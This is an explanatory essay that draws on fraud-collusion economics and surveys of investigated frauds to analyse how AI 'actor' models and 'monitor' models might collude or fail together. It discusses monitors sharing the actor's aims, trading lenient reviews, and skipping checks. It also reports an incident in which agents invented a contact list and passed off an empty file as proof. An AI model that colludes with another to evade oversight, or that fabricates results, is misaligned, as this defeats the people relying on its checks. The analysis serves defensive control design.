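# Lessons from detecting collusion among employees for overseeing multiple AI agents

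## Separation of duties and AI models that check each other

Separation of duties means splitting a task so that the person who does it is not the person who approves or records it. Banks, hospitals and government offices use it to guard against error and occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources. Its best-known weakness is collusion, which occurs when two or more parties, at least one of them meant to check another, act together against the party they work for. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on a similar split, with one AI model doing the work and another reviewing it. How much the second model adds depends on whether the two go wrong separately or together, and auditors have long had to ask the same question about clerks and supervisors.

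### One payment, four people

A company might divide the handling of an $18,000 invoice for ventilation repairs among four people. A site manager requests the payment. A budget holder approves it after comparing the invoice with the contract and checking that the repair was done. A treasury clerk, who can move money but cannot approve requests, pays the invoice. At the end of the month, a bookkeeper who had no part in these steps reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank statement with the ledger and looking for payments that lacked an approved request or went to an account other than the supplier's.

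If the site manager invented the repair firm, he would still have to get a false invoice past the budget holder. A treasury clerk could withdraw money without an approved request, but the bookkeeper would find the discrepancy. The bookkeeper could falsify the ledger but could not move any money. A single employee with all four jobs could submit the false invoice, approve it, pay it, and falsify the ledger to hide the theft.

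US federal agencies follow a version of this rule, set out in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the agencies for Congress. GAO tells managers to give authority over a transaction, custody of the assets and the accounting to different people, and to use substitute controls where an office has too few staff to do so. Auditors mostly say "segregation" instead of "separation", with the same meaning. *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, applies the idea to software permissions. An employee who can create supplier records should not also process invoices, and whoever ordered the goods should not confirm in the accounting system that they arrived. Under the first rule, the site manager would have needed help even to add his invented firm to the supplier list.

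### What the split is worth when the parties fail together

Separation of duties works well because a bad payment requires two failures, which are rarer than one if they are independent. Some invented figures illustrate how much the protection depends on this independence.

Suppose 2% of preparers are dishonest. For simplicity, assume that every preparer submits the same number of payments and that the dishonest ones submit only bad payments. If a checker reviews every payment in good faith but wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones, then 10% of 2%, or one in 500 of all payments, will be bad and get through.

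That multiplication is legitimate only if the checker's lapses have nothing to do with the preparer's dishonesty. Let the checker join a dishonest preparer half the time instead. Half of the bad payments, 1% of the total, now go through by arrangement. Ordinary mistakes on the other half add 0.1%, so the leak is 1.1%, more than five times what it was. In general, if *d* is the share of payments that are bad, *m* the checker's ordinary miss rate and *c* the share of bad payments on which the checker has joined the preparer, the share that gets through is

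*d* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*].

Under the formula, if the checker misses 1% of bad payments instead of 10%, the leak under independence falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. With collusion in half the cases, it falls only from 1.1% to 1.01%. Adding a second checker who also misses 10% gives the same 1.01% if the second colludes whenever the first does. Collusion on just one bad payment in nine is enough to double the original leak from 0.2% to 0.4%.

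"Half the time" is far more often than chance would produce. If 2% of checkers were dishonest too and pairings were random, a dishonest preparer would face a dishonest checker only one time in 50. But a preparer can look for a willing checker, or create one with a side payment, meaning anything of value a worker gives a checker in return for silence. Surveys of investigated frauds find larger losses where several people took part.

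### The actor and the monitor

In the AI version, the *actor* is the model that does the work, and the *monitor* is the model that reviews it and can approve, reject or report it. The actor might write a change to a company's billing software or decide an insurance claim. The monitor reads the result, often with a log of the steps that led to it. The actor roughly corresponds to the site manager, and the monitor to the budget holder. A release system that accepts only approved changes corresponds to the treasury clerk, and a later audit of the logs corresponds to the bookkeeper.

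Some monitors are closer to the bookkeeper than to the budget holder. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI built with its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model to watch the coding agents its staff use. The monitor examines the agents' tool use and internal reasoning after a session has ended and sends suspicious cases to a person, so it can find a bad act but cannot stop one. GAO calls this kind of control detective and tells managers to consider preventive controls first.

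Accountants have begun to write rules for such arrangements. COSO, a committee of five American accounting and finance associations, publishes the internal control framework that GAO harmonises its own standards with. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) includes "multi-model validation" among its methods, which means comparing outputs across independent AI models or against a fixed algorithm. COSO also wants the power to configure an AI system kept separate from the authority to approve its outputs. An engineer who writes the instructions for both the actor and the monitor, and can change either at will, holds both duties, no matter how many models are involved.

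The word "independent" in COSO's advice is hard to apply to AI models, because two models may be copies with the same weights, while two employees are at least different people.

### Shared training is not the same as a shared goal

The actor and the monitor can share training to different degrees. They can be the same model with different instructions, or different models adapted from one base model, the general-purpose network produced by the first and largest stage of training. They can also come from one developer, which tends to reuse its data and methods across models. Even models from rival developers have usually learned from much of the same public text, so using different suppliers does not make the two completely independent.

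*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it matters how closely the models are related. The researchers had large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, write training answers for small student models and then judge the students against each other. They report the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For one pair of students, this was 23.6% when the judge was the same model that wrote the training answers, 19.3% when one of the two models descended from the other, 8.9% when they belonged to the same series of one family, and 2.8% when they came from different series of one family.

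These results come from 2024 models grading the quality of answers, which is quite different from monitoring for misconduct. The effect was also uneven: the score was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with LLaMA 3.3, although each judge was again grading the student it had taught. The score compares two judges, so it would also be near zero if both had the same bias. Still, the judges favoured their own students without any incentive or agreement to do so, and a monitor could be lenient towards a related actor in the same way.

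Two parties share a goal when they work towards the same outcome, whether or not they had the same training. Two accountants whose bonuses depend on the same sales figure share a goal, even if they trained on different continents. Likewise, two models from rival developers share a goal if both are set to close as many claims as possible by Friday. Two copies of one model may not share a goal if one has to finish the work and the other has to find fault with it.

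The distinction is less clear for AI than for accountants, because a model also gets its aims from training. If training left a model with an aim its developer did not want, every copy would have it. An actor and a monitor made from that model would then share an interest before anyone gave them a task, and neither would need a side payment to collude. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Li and colleagues' scores do not help answer it.

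### Three failures with the same result

The leak of 1.1% came from a checker who joined the preparer in half the cases. Two different situations could produce the same number. In one, everybody is honest, 2% of payments are wrong by mistake, and the checker would make half of those mistakes herself, perhaps because she and the preparer were taught a tax rule wrongly on the same course. In the other, she approves every second payment without opening the file. An auditor who knows only how many bad payments got through cannot tell which one occurred.

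The tax rule case is an example of *shared error*, in which two people or two models are wrong on the same items more often than chance would predict, without any agreement between them. The unopened file is an example of *unverified acceptance*, in which someone approves work without the evidence that the rule requires. The distinction between shared error, unverified acceptance and collusion matters to an organisation because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

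Rewards and penalties don't prevent shared errors, because the checker would already report the mistake if she could see it. Replacing her with a colleague who took the same course doesn't help, and neither does using a fresh copy of the same AI model. The checker needs to be one that makes mistakes on different items. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, advise organisations to list which of their agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or a prompting strategy, and to consider diversifying, especially where a model does the verifying. When models share their origins, their errors can become correlated, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence than it seems.

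Having a different model check an agent's work offers no protection if that model does not examine the evidence. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days while humans told them it did not exist. The mix of models from different developers did not prevent the failure. Any agent that had opened the file and asked where the names were would have discovered the error.

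Human reviewers do this too. Reid and colleagues describe how a stream of approval requests wears reviewers down until they approve by reflex. The remedy is to make the checker work with the evidence and to allow enough time for it. COSO contrasts a manager who approves a ledger entry because an AI system matched it to the supporting documents with one who redoes the match on all or a sample of the items and records having done so. Only the second manager has checked anything besides the AI's output. In *Managerial or independent oversight*, New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office suggests reviewing whether overseers can reasonably keep pace with the number of decisions, which is probably a good question to ask first.

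Neither cure works on collusion, because a colluding checker may already be expert, well rested and fully aware of what is in the file. The organisation has to change her incentive to stay silent, for instance by rewarding reports, or stop the pair from counting on each other. It can do the latter through rotation, which moves people or AI models between posts so that the same pair does not stay together, and mandatory leave, an unbroken absence during which someone else does the job. If models collude because of a common interest that came from shared training, a monitor from another developer might help, since it might not have that interest. But if the interest came from a target that both models have to meet, the new monitor will have it too.

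Slipping known bad items into the stream and counting how many the checker stops can partly distinguish the three. Reid and colleagues recommend this for human overseers. In the payment example, a checker who opens only half the files would stop 45% of the planted items. A colluding checker would stop about 90%, because she has no partner behind the planted payments. The checker who learned the tax rule wrongly would also stop about 90%, unless the test happened to include that rule. A poor score therefore suggests unverified acceptance, but a good score does not rule out collusion or shared error. If the checker is an AI monitor and a model from the same family writes the planted errors, that model may leave out the ones the monitor cannot detect.

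### Collusion and override

A control can also fail through *override*, which means that a person with authority bypasses it alone. For example, a finance director might use her own system rights to release a payment that nobody approved. COSO's framework, as summarised in the University of Texas at Austin's *Internal Controls*, lists override and collusion separately among the inherent limits of any control system, along with faulty judgement and error.

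The two are easy to confuse because in both, people inside the organisation get around its rules, and real cases often involve both. A clerk who releases the money on the director's order is colluding if they know there was no good reason for it and take a share, but not if they believe there was one.

According to GAO, separation of duties reduces the risk of override because it leaves fewer things that one manager can do alone, but it cannot eliminate that risk because the manager may collude with someone else. The AI counterpart of the finance director is an administrator, or an agent with very broad permissions, who can switch off the monitor or loosen its settings. More separation of duties is the right way to reduce that risk. In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a set threshold. Several people must approve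 any change to the threshold, and each change is logged and followed by a sample check. This rule stops an administrator from changing the threshold alone, but it does not stop approvers who collude. Adding another approver helps only if that person has some reason to refuse.

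## Economic theory of collusion between a worker and a supervisor

Since Jean Tirole published *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* in 1986, economists have tried to work out how strong a supervisor's incentive to refuse a bribe must be. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, credit Tirole with the first study of bribes in a hierarchy of an owner, a supervisor and a worker. Much of the later work, including theirs, changes one or two of his model's assumptions and recalculates what it costs the owner to ensure honesty.

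### The three-party model

An owner hires a worker for a job that may be easy or hard. The worker knows which it is, but the owner doesn't. If the job is easy, the worker can claim it is hard and keep the difference, which might be worth 100 to him. The owner therefore hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that the job was easy and sometimes finds nothing. The worker knows whether she found proof, but the owner sees only her report. In the standard version, the supervisor can hide proof but cannot invent it, so she can lie only by saying she found nothing, and she cannot frame a worker whose job was hard.

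Before she reports, the two can make a *side contract*, a secret deal in which he promises a side payment and she promises to tell that lie. The model assumes that both keep their promises, although no court would enforce the deal.

A truthful report would cost the worker 100, so he will pay up to 100 to prevent one. Some of that usually gets lost on the way. Cash needs a cover story, and a holiday or a job for a nephew may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker. (Tirole left these losses out in 1986 and added them in a survey in 1992.) If 80% of the value survives the transfer, the most she can get for her silence is 80, and a reward of at least 80 for reporting makes collusion not worth her while. In general, if *s* is what silence is worth to the worker, *k* the share of a side payment that survives the transfer and *r* the reward for reporting, collusion does not pay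 when

*r* ≥ *k* × *s*.

The owner can also lower the right-hand side. If a ban on gifts and some scrutiny of bank accounts cut the surviving share to half, a reward of 50 is enough. If the share stays at 80% but the owner changes the job so that the worker gains only 60 by passing off easy work as hard, a reward of 48 is enough. The second change tends to be expensive, because in these models the owner shrinks the worker's prize by ordering less output than would otherwise be efficient.

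An owner who pays 80 to recover 100 keeps 20. If side payments lost nothing in transfer, the reward would have to be 100, and the owner would gain nothing by catching anyone. Kofman and Lawarree call paying such rewards a "bounty-hunter" scheme.

In theory, the owner can offset this expense by lowering the supervisor's regular pay. If the supervisor finds proof in one job out of ten, a reward of 80 is worth 8 per job on average, so a supervisor who doesn't mind risk would accept 8 less in regular pay. Preventing collusion would then cost the owner nothing, as Tirole found in 1986 for such a supervisor. At the opposite extreme, a supervisor who cannot tolerate any risk is of no use to the owner. Real supervisors are presumably somewhere in between and want extra pay for an uncertain income.

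Some supervisors would report even without a reward. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and has to reward both for refusing to collude. With the figures above, suppose nine supervisors in ten are honest. An owner who pays no reward recovers the 100 in nine cases out of ten, or 90 on average, while one who pays every supervisor 80 keeps 20. Tolerating some collusion looks far better in this calculation, but the calculation leaves out the disadvantage that the paper weighs against it, which is that dishonest auditors weaken the deterrent for the worker.

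### Outside auditors and second supervisors

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), punishing the worker more heavily partly backfires, because the worker then offers the supervisor a larger bribe. If a fine of 50 comes on top of losing the 100, the supervisor's silence is worth 150 to the worker, and the supervisor's reward has to rise from 80 to 120. The paper concludes that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free.

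Their paper distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external ones, who cost money and never collude. The best contract may send in the external auditor at random. Another invented example shows why occasional audits can be enough. An external auditor checks one in four reports of "nothing found" and always discovers the truth. If the auditor finds collusion, the owner takes back the worker's 100 and fines the supervisor 40. The worker keeps his 100 only three times in four, so he will pay a bribe of at most 75 up front, of which 60 reaches the supervisor. She expects to lose 10 in fines, so a reward of 50 now prevents collusion, instead of the 80 needed before.

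If each visit costs 40, the visits add 10 to the average cost of a clean report. The owner saves 30 whenever the supervisor finds proof and spends 10 whenever she doesn't, so the arrangement saves money overall only if she finds proof in more than a quarter of jobs. Where wrongdoing is rare, the owner spends most of the money for visits on rechecking honest reports.

This assumes that the owner will actually send the auditor. Once everyone expects honest reports, an audit seems like a waste of money, and the owner is tempted to skip it. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study an owner who cannot commit to auditing in advance. They find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can then be completely useless, even with very stiff sanctions on fraud. They conclude that this creates a demand for independent external auditors.

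Kofman and Lawarree's 1996 model of two supervisors drops the assumption that is harder to accept, that the outsider never colludes. Both supervisors are corruptible, both see the proof, and they report at the same time without talking to each other. If their reports disagree, the owner rewards the one who told the truth and punishes the liar. If they agree, neither gets anything from the owner. When the reward and punishment are both 60 and the worker splits his entire 100 between the supervisors, each supervisor's outcome depends on the other's report as follows.

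| | Second supervisor reports | Second supervisor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First supervisor reports** | 0 for each | 60 for the first, −10 for the second |
| **First supervisor stays silent** | −10 for the first, 60 for the second | 50 for each |

Each supervisor does better by reporting, whatever the other does. To bribe both, the worker would have to offer each more than 60, but their silence is worth only 100 to him. The owner never pays the reward, since both supervisors tell the truth and their reports agree. The cost of the scheme is the second supervisor's wage, which Kofman and Lawarree give as the reason it is not more common.

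It would be cheaper to send the second supervisor only some of the time. Kofman and Lawarree find that a heavier punishment can make up for the missing visits if the owner sometimes tells the second supervisor her position and keeps the worker guessing, but not if the owner always tells the supervisors who is first and who is second, or never does. The owner sends the second supervisor only after the first has reported nothing, so if she knows that she is second and sees proof, she knows that the first one lied and that she can collect the reward by reporting it. She therefore demands a larger bribe. The worker, who has already paid one bribe and does not know whether she has been told her position, finds it unprofitable to pay that much.

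### Rewards that the worker cannot see

The owner can create the same uncertainty with a single supervisor by varying her incentives at random and telling only her what they are (Ortner and Chassang 2017, *Making Corruption Harder*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018).

Suppose silence is worth 100 to the worker and side payments lose nothing in transfer. If he knows that the supervisor's reward for honesty is 50, an offer just above 50 always succeeds, and he keeps nearly 50. Now let the owner draw the reward evenly from the range 0 to 100. An offer of *b* succeeds with probability *b*/100 and leaves the worker 100 − *b*, so his expected gain is

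(100 − *b*) × *b*/100.

The worker's expected gain from making an offer is highest at *b* = 50, where it equals 25 and the offer fails half the time. The owner has halved the worker's gain without raising the average reward, which is 50 in both cases.

In the paper, the supervisor's incentive is a wage that she loses if the owner catches her in a false report. The model assumes she could earn nothing elsewhere, so the wages here are best read as pay on top of a market wage. Suppose an offence earns the worker 40, prosecution costs him 100, and the owner catches half of all false reports. If the wage is known, the owner has to pay 80. The supervisor then loses 40 on average by lying, and a side payment large enough to cover that uses up the worker's whole profit. The owner can instead secretly pay 80 to 40% of supervisors and nothing to the rest. A worker who offers 40 still makes no profit.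 If he offers a token sum, he gains 40 in the 60% of cases where the supervisor accepts and loses 60 in the 40% where she reports him, so his average gain is zero. This reduces the average wage from 80 to 32. With the best possible spread of wages, the paper's formula gives an average of about 19.

Ortner and Chassang compare this to Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor could not tell an ordinary inspector from one who was almost impossible to bribe.

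Hidden pay can also make bribery easier. Supervisors already differ in how much they dislike taking a bribe, and the worker cannot see that either. If most have strong scruples and only a few would accept a small bribe, paying some supervisors less and others more may make more of them willing to accept the worker's offer than it makes unwilling, in which case a fixed wage is better. Ortner and Chassang show that whether random or fixed pay is better depends on the exact distribution of these scruples, which an owner is unlikely to know. One of their sufficient conditions for random pay to be better is that, under fixed pay, the worker's best offer is no more than half of what he would lose if prosecuted.

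Counting reports is a poor way to judge whether a new scheme has worked, because a fall could mean less crime or more bribery. The paper proposes comparing supervisors who are already paid different wages. If a different mix of these wages would produce more reports if workers' behaviour did not change, then a small move towards that mix reduces crime.

The scheme also fails if a supervisor can prove what she earns, for example by showing the worker a payslip. Ortner and Chassang suggest instead varying how closely the owner rechecks each supervisor's reports, since a supervisor is unlikely to have a document showing this. It also seems fairer, because a supervisor who reports truthfully loses nothing by being watched more closely. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) shows that, in its model, mechanisms that create such gaps between what the worker and the supervisor know can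 eliminate the harm from collusion entirely. This result assumes that the owner can design and commit to the whole arrangement, which few employers can do.

### Confession and repeated dealings

The owner can use the negotiation between worker and supervisor to discourage collusion, because the worker has to reveal something about how much he stands to lose in order to agree on a price. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* describes a scheme in which the owner rewards the supervisor for passing on what she learned, and argues that a worker who foresees this will refuse to bargain at all.

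Leniency for the first to confess creates similar pressure after the deal. Suppose the worker and the supervisor have each gained 50 from a false report. If both keep quiet, the owner has a 10% chance of discovering the fraud and fining each of them 60, so silence costs each an expected 6. If confessing brings the same fine of 60, neither confesses. But suppose the first to confess goes free and keeps the 50. If the supervisor expects the worker to stay silent, confessing saves her the expected 6. If she expects him to confess, silence would cost her the full 60, so she would want to confess first. The worker can reason the same way, so each has to worry that the other will confess first.

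The prospect of more deals keeps the pair colluding, because a supervisor who confesses gives up her 50 from the next one. With these figures, if each trusts the other to stay silent, silence is the better choice as long as the chance of another deal is at least 12% each time (6 divided by 50). A reward of 40 for the first confession raises the required chance to about 51%. Rotation instead lowers the actual chance of another deal by making the two less likely to meet again. Economists have tested both rewards and rotation in laboratory experiments with people.

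The reward cannot be raised without limit. Kofman and Lawarree point out that if it exceeded what the owner recovers, the worker and the supervisor could collude to collect it and share the surplus. They also accept that their scheme with two supervisors becomes weaker if the same people take part repeatedly or if the supervisors can talk to each other. A large organisation with many supervisors to choose from can more easily keep them apart.

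An owner who rotates staff to prevent fraud may also lose some honest cooperation. *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* argues that the same continuing relationships can sustain both productive work and collusive side payments, because both rely on promises that no court enforces. A supervisor who has worked with someone for years may be better able to get good work out of them through informal promises, and kickbacks may even help to keep that going.

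### When the monitor needs no payment

In these models, the supervisor has no stake in the worker's success until the worker pays her. This assumption is reasonable for a bank clerk, but not for an AI monitor that already shares the actor's goal.

The condition for collusion not to pay can be extended to include this. Let *v* be the value that the checker herself places on the bad act going through. It becomes

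*r* ≥ *k* × *s* + *v*.

If *v* is zero, an owner who makes side payments impossible has solved the problem, because *k* is then zero and any reward is enough. If *v* is 90, the same owner still needs a reward of 90. Bans on gifts, closed communication channels and other measures that make bribes more expensive affect only the first term. The formula also understates the owner's problem, because it assumes that reward and aim can be measured in the same units. If a model's aim is some outcome in the world and not a high score, there may be no reward large enough to outweigh it.

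Ortner and Chassang's model assumes that a supervisor's private cost of lying for a criminal is zero or positive. That cost is negative for a monitor that shares the actor's aim, and hidden pay then stops working. If suppressing the evidence is worth 60 to the monitor and the expected penalty is 50, the monitor will suppress it without a bribe. The actor makes no offer, so it doesn't matter that the actor cannot see the monitor's reward.

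Leniency depends on each accomplice fearing its own punishment more than it values the joint result. A monitor might not fear punishment that much, particularly if many other copies of it will pursue the same aim whatever happens to it. The table for the scheme with two supervisors assumes that each can change her report while the other's stays fixed. If both are copies of one model and read the same evidence, they will tend to reach the same answer, so the cells in which only one reports may hardly ever occur. Rotation doesn't help either if the replacement is another copy with the same aim.

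AI models may still bargain with each other. When two agents review each other's work, each can return a lenient review with another, and almost nothing is lost in the transfer, so *k* in the model is close to one. The remedies for human collusion apply here, and the easiest is probably to assign reviews so that no two agents review each other. Agents that keep no memory between sessions should also find it harder to hold each other to a promise, although two copies of the same model might be able to predict each other's behavior without one.

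### Independent evidence and a checker with a different goal

Independent evidence still works when the monitor and the actor share a goal. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the owner detects a false report with some fixed probability, through accounting discrepancies, random rechecks, tips, or consequences that appear later, such as pollution. None of these requires the supervisor's cooperation. For example, a bank statement that comes directly from the bank will show a missing payment even if the actor and the monitor both want to hide it. In the model, however, once a supervisor has filed a false report, the proof against the worker is gone, and the owner can only dismiss the supervisor. This is a reason to record an AI agent's steps before the monitor begins its review, somewhere that neither the agent nor the monitor can edit.

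Random outside audits remain useful for the same reason, but they may be less effective with AI agents than with people. A one-in-four chance of an audit can deter nearly all fraud by an employee who is afraid of losing his job. If an AI agent is not deterred, the same audit rate catches only a quarter of its bad acts. The true effect could be anywhere between these two, since an agent pursuing a particular outcome might still refrain from a bad act if discovery would lead the developer to retrain it. An organisation that doesn't know how its models respond to the threat of an audit should set the audit rate by how many undetected bad acts it can tolerate.

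The outside auditor's goals must differ from the actor's. Kofman and Lawarree assume this in their 1993 model, but an organisation using AI has to establish it. Using another developer's model as the auditor is not enough if the organisation also judges that model by how quickly work gets approved. A person whose job is to find errors, and who gains nothing from approval, is closer to what the theory requires.

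### Setting the monitor's rewards in training

A developer may be able to avoid much of this problem. An employer must take a supervisor's preferences as given and outbid them, but a developer helps shape a model's preferences. It can train the monitor to report, rewarding each correct report and penalising each missed violation, until *v* is zero or negative and there is nothing left to outbid. This is clearly the right remedy where the shared goal comes from a badly chosen target, and it may require only changing how the monitor is scored. Training is less certain to work on an aim that the developer did not intend and does not know about.

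Training also requires someone who can tell true reports from false ones. If the developer's graders miss a bad act, they will mark the monitor's silence as correct and reinforce it. Raising the reward for reports does not solve this problem. Ortner and Chassang note that when an owner can verify reports only some of the time, a large enough payment for accusations makes it profitable to accuse everyone. If graders catch half of all false accusations and deduct 40 points for each one they catch, the monitor loses an average of 20 points per false accusation. Accusing honest actors is then worthwhile if the reward is above 20 points and the monitor keeps it even when caught.

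A training reward also differs from a wage. The supervisor in the economic models decides whether to report based on the reward she expects to receive when she does. A monitor in use usually receives no reward and acts on the dispositions it acquired in training. These could be a general readiness to report misconduct or a narrower habit of reporting the kinds of misconduct that appeared in training. Both would earn the same score in training, so the developer cannot tell from the score which one the monitor has.

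## What surveys of investigated frauds show

Economic models can show when a bribe would be profitable, but not how often people collude or what exposes them. The largest collection of real cases comes from a survey run every two years by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 usable responses out of 10,276 received. Each respondent described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who did it.

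Because the survey asks examiners for their largest case, it over-represents expensive frauds. About 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years, so the case each of them reported may be the largest of more than 20. If groups steal more than individuals, frauds with several perpetrators will also be more common in the survey than in examiners' ordinary work.

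### Losses by number of perpetrators

One person acted alone in 51% of the cases, two people took part in 18%, and three or more took part in 31%. The table shows the losses. In each row, a quarter of the frauds cost less than the lower quartile, and a quarter cost more than the upper quartile.

| Perpetrators | Cases with a known loss | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
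| One | 1,050 | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 373 | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 631 | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

About three quarters of the frauds by three or more perpetrators cost more than the median fraud by one person, since the lower quartile of losses for the larger groups is above that median. Frauds with two or more perpetrators make up half of the cases but appear to account for roughly three quarters of the money lost, based on multiplying the number of cases in each row by the average loss. This estimate is approximate because ACFE capped the most extreme losses before averaging.

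ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), which covers 1,921 cases, has almost the same figures for groups of three or more, with a lower quartile of $64,000 and a median of $329,000. But the median for one person that year was $75,000, which is above the larger groups' lower quartile. The ratio between the two medians grew from 4.4 in that report to 5.9 because lone perpetrators took less, while groups took about the same.

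The share of cases with more than one perpetrator fell from 54% to 49% between the two editions. Part of the drop is probably due to a change in where the cases came from. In the 2026 edition, only 33% of cases in the United States and Canada had more than one perpetrator, compared with roughly 60% elsewhere. The two countries' share of all cases rose from 38% to 43% between editions, which alone would lower the overall figure by one to two percentage points.

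Group frauds lasted about as long as frauds by one person, although one would expect them to last longer if accomplices mainly helped to hide them. In 2026 the median duration was 12 months whether one, two, or three or more people took part, and in 2024 it was 12, 12 and 14 months respectively. Groups took more per month. An accomplice may make a fraud harder to find but is also one more person who might talk or get careless, and these effects could cancel out. The best-hidden group frauds may also still be running and therefore be missing from the survey.

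The difference in losses looks smaller per person. If two people split $125,000 equally, each gets $62,500, not much more than the $55,000 that one person typically takes alone. With the 2024 medians, each would get $67,500, less than the lone perpetrator's $75,000. A pair therefore seems to cost an employer about as much as two people stealing separately. Three people sharing $324,000 would get $108,000 each, but ACFE does not report how many people were in the larger groups.

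Rank may also explain part of the gap. The median loss was $475,000 when the main perpetrator was an owner or executive and $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. Executives can draw in more people, but they can also steal more alone. ACFE does not publish losses by rank and number of perpetrators together, so it is unclear how much of the $324,000 comes from having accomplices and how much from having a senior person in the group.

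### Accomplices inside and outside the organisation

When ACFE asked who else took part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. The median loss was $200,000 with other employees as accomplices, $240,000 with vendors and $372,000 with customers.

One possible reason why frauds with outside accomplices cost more is that the accomplices can supply evidence that looks genuine. A site manager who invents a repair firm has to forge its invoices. If a real contractor is involved, the contract and the invoice can both show the same inflated price, and an honest budget holder who compares them will see no discrepancy. Separation of duties inside the company does little to catch this unless someone gets a price from another source.

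ACFE counts any fraud with two or more perpetrators as collusion, whether or not one of them was supposed to check the other. This includes two warehouse workers who steal boxes together and a buyer who takes kickbacks from a supplier. Since the checker would normally be another employee, a rough guess is that at most half of ACFE's group cases involved a checker colluding with the person they were supposed to check, and the true share could be much lower.

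Collusion is also more common in some types of fraud than in others. ACFE found more than one perpetrator in 62% of corruption cases and in more than half of financial statement frauds, thefts of noncash assets such as stock, and schemes involving false refunds or voided sales. The corruption figure is high partly by definition, because a bribe needs someone to pay it and someone to take it. Even so, 38% of corruption cases were recorded as having only one perpetrator. ACFE's category includes conflicts of interest, which an employee can have alone, and some examiners may also have left out the person who paid the bribe.

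However, corruption does not account for all the group fraud. It featured in 45% of all cases. If 62% of those cases had several perpetrators, and 49% of all cases did, then nearly four in ten of the cases without corruption must also have had several. Corruption cases had a higher median loss than the whole sample ($150,000 against $104,000), so corruption probably contributes to the difference in losses between groups and individuals.

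### How the frauds came to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External audit exposed only 2%, down from 3% in the 2024 edition, although 83% of the victims had external auditors check their financial statements. ACFE notes that organisations typically have such audits for purposes besides finding fraud. The low figure may also reflect who answered the survey, since 22% of respondents were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors.

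Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% came from anonymous sources. (Some cases had more than one source.) Tips from employees alone exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds. This is encouraging for anyone worried about collusion, because a worker who bribes a checker cannot easily bribe every colleague and customer who might notice something. An AI actor and its monitor may have no such bystanders. Unless other people or models see their work, the organisation loses tips, which were the main source of detection in ACFE's cases.

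Among whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel such as a hotline, 32% first told their direct supervisor, which is a bad choice if the supervisor is an accomplice. ACFE does not publish detection methods separately for lone and group frauds, so tips may expose more or less than 43% of group frauds.

One of ACFE's claims about tips does not follow from its own numbers. It says employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had such training and 29% did not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained employees would have sent about 67% of the tips even if training made no difference. After adjusting for this, tips were about 1.2 times as common where there was training. The 2024 figures (67% of whistleblowers, 63% of organisations) give nearly the same result.

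ACFE gives two sets of median losses by detection method, and they do not agree. In the statistical table at the end of its 2026 chapter on detection, the median is $138,000 for both tips and internal audit, $93,000 for management review, $334,000 for external audit and $500,000 for frauds that organisations learned about from the police. The table covers only 1,044 cases, and tips make up a third of them, compared with 43% in the whole sample, so it may not be representative. The amounts also do not show which method limits losses best. The police are more likely to hear about a large fraud, and external auditors look for errors big enough to distort the accounts, so both would tend to find large frauds even if they worked quickly.

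### Frauds that nobody found

ACFE's survey includes only frauds that were discovered, so the true share committed by groups depends on how often employers miss them. If employers discover half of all frauds by one person but only a quarter of those by groups, the 49% in ACFE's sample would correspond to about 66% of all frauds. If groups are easier to catch because more people can talk, and employers discover three quarters of group frauds but still half of those by one person, the true share would be about 39%. The survey is consistent with both estimates.

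Examiners can also miss an accomplice in a fraud they do discover. A supervisor who took a side payment may say that she was busy and signed without looking. If the examiner believes her, the survey records the case as the work of one person. ACFE asks what control weakness contributed most to each fraud, and the leading answers are a lack of controls (33%), override of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). Collusion is not among the published answers. In some of the cases that lacked review, the manager presumably accepted the work without checking it, and in others the manager may have had a reason not to look.

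Employers may also not want to find the second person. QSB Insight's *Partners in White Collar Crime*, an interview with the accounting researcher Pamela Murphy, discusses why firms are more comfortable blaming a "lone wolf" than the organisation's climate. An employer who stops investigating after one dismissal will understate how often people worked together.

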